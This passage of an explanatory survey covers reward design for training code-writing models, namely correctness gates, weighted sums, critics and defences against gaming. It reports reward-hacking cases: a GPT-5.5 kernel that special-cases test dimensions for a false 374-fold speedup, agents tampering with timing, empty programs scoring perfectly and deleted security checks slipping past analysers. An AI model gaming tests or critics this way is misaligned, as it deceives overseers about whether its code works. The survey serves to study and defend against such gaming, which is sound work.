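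The weighted sum hurt CWM far less than the 7B model. With the weighted sum, 68.3% of CWM's programs were correct, compared with 70.2% with the threshold, and nearly as many were fast as with the threshold. This may be because a strong model usually writes at least one correct program per group, so the fastest wrong program seldom earns the highest reward. The evidence against weighted sums is therefore strongest for models that often fail.

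On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of contest problems, correctness fell from 56.4% to 53.9% for CWM and from 44.2% to 40.6% for the 7B model. CWM's typical correct program was faster than the baseline's in 83% of comparisons. Chambon and colleagues note that these tests are too short to penalise slow algorithms, and that CWM's success rate over ten attempts hardly changed. Still, the result suggests that the threshold may reduce correctness somewhat on unfamiliar problems.

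In these experiments, training for correctness alone may also have made code slower. Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps of this training, the share of Qwen 2.5 32B's programs that were correct rose from 49.2% to 54.8%, while the share that were both correct and in the fastest half fell from 22.2% to 21.1%. The fast share of correct programs therefore fell from 45% to 39%. A Goodhart effect could explain this decline, but the model may also have learned to solve harder problems, for which fast solutions are more difficult to find.

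### Four other reward designs

A weighted sum can work when the model revises an existing program. Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, gave a model a problem, a program and its measured performance, and asked for a more efficient version. They repeated this several times and kept the better version each time. Their reward is

R = β_f R_format + β_c R_correct + β_e R_efficiency

where the βs are weights. The correctness part is 1 for repairing a wrong program, 0.5 for keeping a correct one correct, −0.5 for leaving a wrong one wrong and −1 for breaking a correct one. The efficiency part depends on the relative improvement over the input program, so the model doesn't earn the same credit for an easy problem on which every program is fast.

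With GRPO, the share of correct programs rose from 47% to 62%, and the likelihood of beating human submissions on a combined measure of time and memory rose from 31% to 45%. Du and colleagues thus improved both correctness and efficiency with a reward that adds the two, although revising a program repeatedly is easier than writing a fast one in a single attempt. But Chambon and colleagues report that the share of solutions slower than every human reference also rose, from 0.33% to 7.33%.

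Feng and colleagues trained for correctness first. In the first stage, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to prefer the better program in each pair. The better program was the correct one in 90% of the pairs and the faster of two correct ones in the other 10%. The second stage used RLOO with a mild correctness gate. A program that failed a test earned 0, the slowest passing program in a group earned 1, and the fastest earned up to 2.

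The second-stage reward uses the logarithm of the number of processor instructions. With natural logarithms, the fastest passing program gets a reward of about 1.7 if it needs half as many instructions as the slowest, but only 1.01 if it needs 1% fewer. Small measurement errors therefore have little effect. Averaged over two benchmarks, correctness rose from 77.4% to 87.6% and the speed score from 76.2 to 83.9. RLOO without the first stage reached 86.2% and 79.0, so training for correctness first helped speed more than it helped correctness.

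Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their reward has seven parts. A program earns 0.05 each for following the required format, having valid syntax and compiling, 0.25 for running without errors, and 0.60 for passing every test. It can earn up to 0.30 more for structural similarity to a reference solution and up to 0.20 for speed, but the speed part counts only if all tests pass.

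With these weights, a wrong program scores at most 0.70 and a correct one at least 1.00, so a wrong program never outscores a correct one. But similarity to the reference solution can outweigh speed. A correct program with the same structure and speed as the reference scores 1.30, while one with a completely different structure scores at most 1.20, however fast it is. The reward may therefore discourage a model from finding a better algorithm than the reference solution's.

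The 7B model trained with CorrGRPO solved 24.1% of 228 LeetCode problems, compared with 15.8% for ordinary GRPO and 14.9% before training. Of its correct programs, 51% ran faster than the reference, compared with 45% for GRPO. CorrGRPO also had the highest average correctness over four benchmarks at every model size. The speed results for the smaller models are less reliable because the speed score covers only solved problems. The 0.5B model had the best speed score, 67.9%, but solved only about nine problems.

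Of these designs, only *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) includes security. It trains a 1.3B model with R = 0.6 × R_func + 0.4 × R_sec, where R_sec falls when the static analyser Bandit finds a problem. To make the reward less sparse, R_func gives 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if the code also runs without errors and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed.

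These weights can give a wrong program a higher reward than a correct one. A program that prints a wrong answer but triggers no warnings earns 0.76, while one that passes every test but has a security score of 0.3 earns 0.72.

The evaluation was too small to show whether the method works. Sijwali and Saha, who call their work a pilot study, tested each version of the model on 20 problems, and the best version passed at least one test on one of them. Bandit found no security problems in any evaluated program, so every program had the same security score. If that also happened in training, the security score had no effect, because GRPO and similar methods compare each reward with the average, which cancels any constant. SecCoderX, another system for secure code, judges security with a trained model instead.

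### Choosing weights and thresholds

Even a sum with carefully chosen weights can overlook good programs. Suppose there are three correct programs. The first scores 1 for speed and 0 for security, the second scores 0 for speed and 1 for security, and the third scores 0.45 for both. Switching from any one of them to another loses speed or security, so all three are on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another.

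If w is the weight on speed, the three programs get rewards of w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced program never gets the highest reward. Yet it may be the only one the shop can use. Requiring at least 0.4 on both scores would select it, and so would multiplying the two scores.

Average scores can hide this problem. A model that writes the fast, insecure program half the time and the slow, secure one the other half averages 0.5 on both measures, which looks better than 0.45. But a customer of the shop uses one program, which is either insecure or very slow. An evaluator should therefore count the programs that meet every requirement, as the joint measures of function and security do.

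Feng and colleagues found that when they trained a model only on preference pairs, a larger share of speed pairs generally made its programs faster but less often correct. On the EvalPerf benchmark, with no speed pairs, 87.2% of programs were correct and the speed score was 84.6. With half speed pairs, the figures were 81.9% and 87.6. With only speed pairs, they were 74.7% and 84.8, both worse than with the even mixture.

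The developer who writes the reward chooses the weights, usually without asking the people who will use the software. With equal weights on correctness, speed and security, Program 2, which is slow but secure, could tie with Program 3, which is fast but lets an attacker read the shop's orders. The shop's customers are unlikely to consider them equally good. The scale of each score matters too, since doubling the range of the speed score has the same effect as doubling its weight.

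Masud and colleagues found that none of the methods they surveyed takes the Pareto frontier into account. They recommend putting the scores on a common scale before adding them, treating correctness as a constraint, and reporting how much the results change with the weights. Thresholds are value judgements, as weights are, but they're easier to discuss with users. A shop owner can say that a search must take less than a second, but probably can't say how many points of security a second is worth.

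### How a speed score becomes a proxy

Once speed is part of the reward, a model can optimise the measured speed instead of the real one, a kind of exploitation known as reward hacking. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 problems in which models write programs for graphics processors that are meant to run faster than PyTorch, a widely used software library.

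One problem is to write ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The tests used only numbers between 0 and 1, so the right answer was always the input itself. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the dimensions used in the tests. The program passed, and the benchmark recorded a 374-fold speedup.

A correctness gate doesn't help here, because the program passes it. The gate could even make the problem worse if the reward for passing programs has no upper limit. Under a reward equal to the speedup, like the one used to train SuperCoder, this program would get 187 times the reward of a program that legitimately doubled the speed.

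Zhang and colleagues reran the evaluation, testing each program on the original inputs and on copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They also turned on a standard setting that lets PyTorch use the processor's fast circuits for multiplying matrices. The original benchmark had left this setting off, so a model's program could appear fast just by using those circuits.

With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its programs typically took about 14% longer than PyTorch. It was still the best of seven models, and the others averaged between 0.47 and 0.80.

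The slow baseline accounted for more of the correction than the weak tests did. The baseline alone affected 21.2% of the problems, the extra tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%. Some programs that failed the extra tests had unintentional numerical errors. Models can still write faster code. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, and when Zhang and colleagues used a number format for which PyTorch's fast circuits are on by default, the model's average speedup was 1.63 on problems that combine several operations.

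Faster programs can also use more memory, which the score omits. Peak memory use was higher than PyTorch's in 28% of GPT-5.5's correct programs. A program that runs twice as fast but needs three times the memory may crash on a busy server.

Other programs have earned false speed scores by interfering with the measurement, reusing earlier results or leaving out part of the work. Lin, Modi and colleagues flagged 14.5% of AI agents' submissions for reward hacking while developing a benchmark at Nvidia (*SOL-ExecBench*, 2026).

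### Defences for a speed score

The first defence is to vary the inputs, so that a shortcut that works only on the test data is less likely to pass. Lin and colleagues checked each program several times on random inputs of various sizes. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes fixed but changed the values, because the ReLU program used its shortcut only at the expected size and would have passed a test that varied only the size. The two approaches catch different shortcuts, so a developer should use both.

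The program under test should also be unable to affect how it is timed. Lin and colleagues run each submission in its own process, fix the processor's clock speed, clear stored data before every timed run and check that nobody has altered the timing functions. They also check that the work is complete when the clock stops and that the program has returned a full result. A language model reviews the code for suspicious patterns, and a person examines any program that might become a new baseline. These rules also forbid a few legitimate techniques.

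Physical limits provide another check. For each problem, Lin and colleagues estimate T_SOL, the shortest time in which the processor could perform the necessary calculations and move the necessary data. If T_b is the time of a baseline program and T_k the time of the new one, the speed score is

S = 1 / (1 + (T_k − T_SOL) / (T_b − T_SOL))

The evaluators multiply the speed score, S, by 1 if the program is correct and by 0 if it isn't. A correct program scores 0.5 if it is as fast as the baseline and 1 if it reaches the physical limit. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a correct program that takes 75 scores 0.67. If a program appears to take 2 microseconds, which is below the limit, the evaluators investigate it rather than give it a huge reward, although the estimate of the limit may also be wrong.

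No fixed set of checks is likely to catch everything. After both of their corrections, Zhang and colleagues had two language models examine the 453 programs that still beat PyTorch, then reviewed those that both flagged and found four cheats. When they withheld the test inputs and dimensions from the prompt and had the models write these programs again, none of the cheats still worked. They also warn that a model that learns which hidden tests it fails could adapt to those tests without fixing its program. Reinforcement learning gives a model this kind of feedback through the reward, so developers need a separate set of tests, with its own inputs and timing, that never influences training.

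## Using several critics to judge generated code

A model can game any single measure in its reward, so some researchers divide the judging among several critics. A critic is a tool or model that scores the code or looks for its faults, and it is separate from the model that writes the code.

### Predicting rewards and finding faults

In reinforcement learning, "critic" traditionally means a network that estimates the reward a model can expect. CodeRL, the system of Le and colleagues, has such a critic as its second network. The critic takes the problem and the program as input and estimates, at every token, the probability of each of four outcomes: the program doesn't compile (reward −1), stops with an error (−0.6), fails at least one test (−0.3) or passes every test (+1). These estimates determine how much each token counts when training updates the model.

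CodeRL's critic learns only to predict test results. It helps a model learn more from the tests, but it can't distinguish between the shop's four programs because they all pass.

Other critics look for faults. One might report that the code puts a customer's name into a query without protecting against injection, or supply an input that makes the program fail. People or tools can verify these claims, which can cover qualities the tests don't check.

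### A separate critic for each quality

One proposal is to use separate critics for correctness, speed, security and readability. A model writes several programs, each critic examines them for one quality, and a person or a fixed rule chooses one. Separate reports reveal a serious flaw that good scores on other qualities would hide if all the scores were added together. The engineer Eric Drexler described the general form of this approach in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). Developers use separate systems with limited tasks instead of one AI agent that plans, judges and acts. Some systems generate proposals, others criticise them, and people decide which to carry out.

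How much a second critic adds depends on whether the critics make the same mistakes. Suppose two critics each miss 20% of flawed programs. If their misses are independent, both miss the flaw in only 4% of these programs. If they always miss the same programs, the figure stays at 20% and the second critic is useless. In general, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each critic and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 12%.

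Giving one language model two sets of instructions is unlikely to produce two independent critics, because both will have the blind spots the model acquired in training. Critics that use different methods, such as a timer and a simulated attack, are more likely to be independent. If that isn't possible, they can at least be different models with different training data, and each should give its verdict without access to the other's. They should also differ from the model that wrote the code. Even then, they may all rely on the same task description. If it omits the rule that only staff may see customers' orders, every critic may miss code that breaks it.

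### A vulnerability detector as a reward

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, built a system called SecCoderX around a security critic. They decided against using a static analyser as the critic because analysers are slow, cover a limited range of weaknesses and often need code that compiles. They proceeded in three steps:

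1. They created training tasks from real code with known vulnerabilities. For each piece of code, a language model suggested several kinds of software in which it might occur, then wrote programming tasks likely to lead to the same weakness. This produced about 24,000 tasks, covering 24 types of weakness in five languages.
2. They trained an 8B model to detect vulnerabilities. It first learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, then earned rewards for correct verdicts. Since each task was designed around one type of weakness, they could tell the detector which type to look for.
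3. They trained the code-writing model with GRPO, using the detector's verdict as part of the reward.

On average across four datasets of labelled code, the detector found 81% of the vulnerable programs, and 59% of its warnings were correct. Its score combining these two measures was 67.9, slightly better than GPT-4.1's 66.3.

The detector would approve of an empty program, so the reward needs something to protect function. Wu and colleagues considered it too expensive to write tests for so many tasks. They instead compare each program with the one that the model wrote for the same task before training. The reward is

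r = f + v + l + v × l × (1 + a)

Here f is 1 if the answer has the right format and 0 otherwise, and v is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerability and 0 if it finds one. The length score, l, is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the earlier one, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. The last term, a, measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1.

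| Program | f | v | l | a | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vulnerability found, similar length | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Vulnerability found, similar length | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| No vulnerability found, 40% shorter | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Empty | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3.0 |

The formula stops empty code from getting the highest reward, but it also rewards an insecure program of the original length more than a secure one that is 40% shorter. This could discourage a model from replacing a long, fragile routine with a short call to a safe library function, which is often the better repair. The reward also never checks whether a program works, so a model that gave wrong answers before training can earn the full reward while still giving them.

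Wu and colleagues evaluated the result using what they called the effective safety rate, which is the average of the programs' scores for functionality, with every insecure program counted as zero. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, averaged over two benchmarks. SafeCoder and ProSec are earlier methods for training models to write secure code.

| Training | Secure | Functional score | Effective safety rate |
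|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

SecCoderX avoided the heavy losses of the other two methods and raised the effective safety rate by 3.4 points, or about 10% of its starting value. Most of this gain came from CyberSecEval, a benchmark that used fixed rules to judge security and a language model to judge function. On CWEval, which runs tests for both, the rate rose only from 32.9% to 34.3%, or fewer than two of its 119 tasks, and the functional score fell by 4 points. For CodeLlama-7B, another of the three models tested, the effective safety rate on CWEval fell slightly. The evidence that SecCoderX produces more programs that are both working and secure is therefore weaker than the 10% figure suggests.

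Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Without the length score, the share of secure programs fell by 5.7 points. Without the similarity score, the functional score fell by 5.6 points, but the effective safety rate rose by 0.5 points because more of the programs were secure. Keeping a program close to its earlier version seems to protect function partly by ruling out some security repairs.

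### A critic that proposes the test most likely to fail

SecCoderX trains the code-writing model to satisfy a fixed detector. *RLAC*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), trains the critic along with the model. The critic learns to find a test that the program fails, since a single failure is enough to prove the program wrong.

Let R be 1 if a program passes a test and 0 if it fails. The writer tries to maximise the average value of R, and the critic tries to minimise it by choosing the tests. If the critic always found a failing test where one existed, the average would equal the share of programs that were completely correct. A round of training works like this:

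1. The writer produces eight programs for a problem.
2. The critic reads each program and proposes two test inputs, without expected outputs.
3. A validator, which is ordinary software, runs each input on the program and on a reference solution. If the outputs differ, the program fails.
4. Training makes the writer more likely to produce programs like those that passed, and the critic more likely to propose tests like those that exposed a failure.

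A good critic reading Program 4 might propose the names "Christopher Robins" and "Christopher Robinson" as test inputs. Running the test would show whether the critic was right, so nobody would have to trust its reasoning about the assembly code.

The validator's accuracy depends on its reference solutions. The dataset had none, so Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write them and kept those that passed the dataset's own tests. GPT-4o had written these tests, and some are wrong, so a reference solution may contain the kind of fault that the critic is supposed to find. If a program has the same fault as the reference, the validator will miss it, and a correct program may lose its reward for disagreeing with a faulty reference. The gains were similar when GPT-4o wrote the reference solutions, which makes it less likely that the gains depended on tendencies the Qwen models share.

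The next table gives the average pass@1 over nine benchmark scores for two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Training | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 55.1% |
| Reward from a fixed scoring model (AceCoder-RM) | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Reward from the dataset's tests (AceCoder-Rule) | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| RLAC | 53.2% | 56.6% |

RLAC beat ordinary test-based training by less than one point in both versions, but it used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, and 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million. The saving in test runs is less valuable than it looks, because running a test takes little compute and RLAC has to call a language model to propose each one.

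When Wu and colleagues stopped training the critic, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's proposals became minor variations on earlier ones, and the writer learned to avoid them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the writer scored 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the learning one. That difference is only two problems, so the decline in the frozen critic's success is better evidence for continuing to train the critic.

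The same thing happened when the researchers trained a model to write short biographies. With a frozen critic, the model made fewer errors but stated fewer correct facts (an average of 17.8, versus 21.6 with a learning critic). Its accuracy score was slightly higher, but it had partly learned to say less.

For code, RLAC has so far tested only correctness. A critic could also propose inputs that make a program slow, which a timer could confirm, or hostile inputs for a security test. Readability would be harder to include because no software can quickly check whether a person would understand the program.

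### Why a reviewer for people needs different priorities

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a critic that OpenAI built to review programmers' proposed code changes. The critic can also read the rest of the project and run code. Human evaluators found that a version trained for reviewing made fewer wrong or unimportant comments than GPT-5 given only the changed lines.

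Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make a comment only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. They express the net benefit as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that finding a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 10 minutes, because programmers start to ignore the reviewer. A comment about a bug is worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If the comment is about a small stylistic problem and would save only 6 minutes, the chance has to be at least about 94%.

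No person has to read the warnings during training, so Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms there in order to catch more mistakes. The training system also has extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real projects often has to infer what the programmer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single reviewer used for both training and real projects could fail at both. A model trained too hard to satisfy its critic may also start to write overly cautious or stylised code, which is harder to review.

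However, false alarms in training are sometimes harmful. If a critic wrongly rejects a random tenth of good programs, the errors mostly slow down learning, but if it rejects every program that uses a certain safe function, the model will learn to avoid that function.

OpenAI reports that its automated reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent. An edit to the code followed 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the comments on changes written by people. An edit doesn't prove that the comment was right, but these figures do come from real work. By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day outside OpenAI, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive, though the programmers who react may not be typical.

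The reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so the reviewer may not be independent. On a set of known bugs, it found a larger share of the bugs in human code than in Codex's code, especially when it had little computing time. Shared blind spots could explain this gap, but Codex's bugs may also be harder to find. The test can't measure blind spots directly because it includes only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer found and people confirmed. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code so far, and say they are watching for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks.

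### Four critics and the shop's four programs

Suppose the shop gives each of its four programs to four critics. The correctness critic runs new tests, the speed critic times the program on a million records, the security critic reads the function and attacks it, and the readability critic is a language model that rates the code. Each critic scores the program from 0 to 1.

| Program | Correctness | Speed | Security | Readability | Average |
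|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: hash table and parameterised query | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 2: compares every name with every record | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 3: pastes the name into the query | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 4: inline assembly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.85 |

Program 1's security score is a false alarm. The critic flags the function for not checking who is asking for the orders, but the shop's web page does this before it calls the function. A critic that could read the whole project might have found this check. The same criticism would apply to the other programs, but language models' comments aren't always consistent.

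The critics also miss the fault in Program 4. The correctness critic tests it with O'Brien, the name on which Program 3 fails, and with some random long names, but no two of these long names share their first 16 characters. The security critic tries to attack the query and doesn't check whether the program could confuse two customers.

If any critic can veto a program by scoring it below 0.5, the shop rejects all four programs, including the good one. Adding critics under this rule causes more good programs to be rejected. If each critic wrongly rejects 10% of good programs and these errors are independent, four critics together reject 34% of them, and ten reject 65%.

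If the shop averages the scores, it chooses Program 4, which shows some customers other people's orders. The missed bug leaves Program 4 with full marks for correctness, which outweigh its low score for readability. The false alarm lowers Program 1's average below Program 4's.

The shop could instead have a person review disputed programs. Programs 2 and 3 don't need this review, because the timer and the attack have already shown their faults. The complaints about Programs 1 and 4 are only opinions, so a programmer looks into them. She finds the check on the web page and clears Program 1. She can't work out what Program 4 does with long names, so she rejects it.

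Referral gives the best result here, but it takes human time and works only if a critic flags a problem. Without the readability critic, Program 4 would have had perfect scores and nobody would have looked at it. To guard against such cases, the shop could also have someone inspect a random sample of the programs that every critic passed.

### Critics compared with repeated sampling

Critics take computing time that a developer could use to generate more programs instead. In a review published as a single-author preprint, Kadam compared several techniques with best-of-n sampling at the same number of model calls. The sampler discarded programs that failed the example tests in the prompt, then kept the one with the lowest weighted count of warnings from static analysers. This baseline therefore uses critics too, but only to choose among finished programs, not to guide revisions.

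The main comparison used four models. The next table counts the results with four calls per task on four measures that the sampler didn't optimise: code complexity, a language model's rating, and the CWEval and BaxBench security scores. That makes 16 comparisons for each technique.

| Technique | Better than best-of-4 | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for good code | 0 | 7 | 9 |
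| Planning before writing | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Model criticises and revises its own code | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Separate reviewer model | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Supplying style guides and secure examples | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Revising in response to analyser warnings | 1 | 10 | 5 |

A separate reviewer did better than self-criticism, but neither was clearly better than using the calls to generate more samples. Most techniques improved on a single attempt, but Kadam concludes that these gains came largely from the extra calls. With only one call, asking for good code increased the number of maintainability warnings on all four models.

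Revising code in response to analyser warnings left 7.5 to 10.5 fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines than best-of-4 did. But a language model judge rated the revised code lower for all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and a second judge from another company rated it lower for three. Human ratings showed no clear difference. The revisions evidently removed warnings without making the code better by other standards.

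With best-of-n, drawing more programs lowered the share that passed the hidden tests of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, on two of the four models. The sampler ranks programs that pass the example tests by their warnings, so it may pick a wrong program with fewer warnings over a correct one with more. Drawing more samples gives it more chances to do so.

Kadam then tested 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B, and judged each by the main score for the quality it was meant to improve. Only CodeChain beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, though about two techniques would be expected to do so by chance. Another 22 did clearly worse, and the remaining 43 showed no clear difference. SecCoderX was among the techniques that did not clearly beat best-of-n.

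Judging code with a single critic can be misleading. Compared with best-of-n, 23 of the 29 security techniques produced code that triggered fewer warnings from CyberSecEval's rule-based detector, but only six of the 29 produced a larger share of programs that were both functional and secure on CWEval. SecCoderX also gained more on CyberSecEval than on CWEval in its own evaluation.

These results don't rule out an advantage for critics in other settings. Kadam matched the number of calls but not their length, and most of the tasks were short functions. The 66 techniques might also perform differently on a stronger model. The comparison also disadvantages methods that use critics in training, because most of them need only one call per program afterwards, while the sampler used about four. Three of the ten training methods scored higher than best-of-2 on every measure of their target, though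 the differences may be due to chance. A company that generates millions of programs could save enough by making one call for each to justify the cost of training.

### How models game analysers and judges

Code can easily satisfy static analysers without being useful. Kadam cites a user study in which reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had passed CodeQL's checks. In another study, effectively empty output got a perfect maintainability score. A model trained only on a reward for code quality learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments.

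An analyser can also miss the removal of a protection. Researchers who had a model repeatedly improve code found that the rate of hidden security damage rose from 12.5% to 20.8% when they added a static analyser as a gate. The analyser's rules were written to detect dangerous code, so they didn't flag it when the model deleted a defensive check.

Language models used as judges can consider more than a fixed set of rules, but their reliability varies. In one study that Kadam cites, a model's readability scores for Python code barely correlated with human ratings (0.02). Kadam's own judge, which used a detailed rubric and corrected for the length of the code, had a correlation of 0.79 with Kadam's ratings. The length correction matters because judges tend to prefer longer answers, which lets a model raise its score by writing more.

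Judges seem to be better at recognising blatant cheating. The benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) gives coding agents programming problems in an environment that makes cheating easy. *EvilGenie* compared a language-model judge with held-out tests, which the agents couldn't see, and checked both against human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the held-out tests added very little. But the agents hadn't been trained to deceive that judge, and a critic can become less effective once a model trains against it, as RLAC's frozen critic illustrates.

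### Whether more critics remove the proxy problem

Four critics together are still only a proxy for code quality. They omit some qualities, such as memory use, and a model can learn during training to exploit their errors in judging the others. Adding a fifth critic for memory use would fill that gap but leave the other gaps and the exploitable errors.

Adding critics can greatly reduce the share of approved programs that are flawed. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are good and 80% are flawed, and that critics approve all the good ones but each misses 10% of the flawed ones. With one critic, 29% of the approved programs are flawed. With two independent critics who must both approve, the figure is 4%, and with four it is 0.04%. A shortcut that gets past a timing test probably won't also get past a simulated attack, so it may be easier for the model to write a good program than to get a flawed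 one past every critic.

The calculation assumes the model has not yet been trained against the critics. In a training run of 10 million programs, 8 million would be flawed, and about 800 of those would get past all four critics. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like these 800, as well as good ones. If some of the 800 share a trick that works on many problems, the flawed share of approved programs can rise far above 0.04%. The critics' mistakes are then no longer independent, because the model has learned to write flawed programs that all four approve.

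Independent critics therefore make gaming harder but not impossible, and they work best if they change during training, as RLAC's critic does. A developer can also keep some critics out of training, as with the tests for a speed score. For example, one security critic can help set the reward while another, which uses a different method, only evaluates the results. If their verdicts increasingly differ, the model may have learned to satisfy the first critic without writing safer code.
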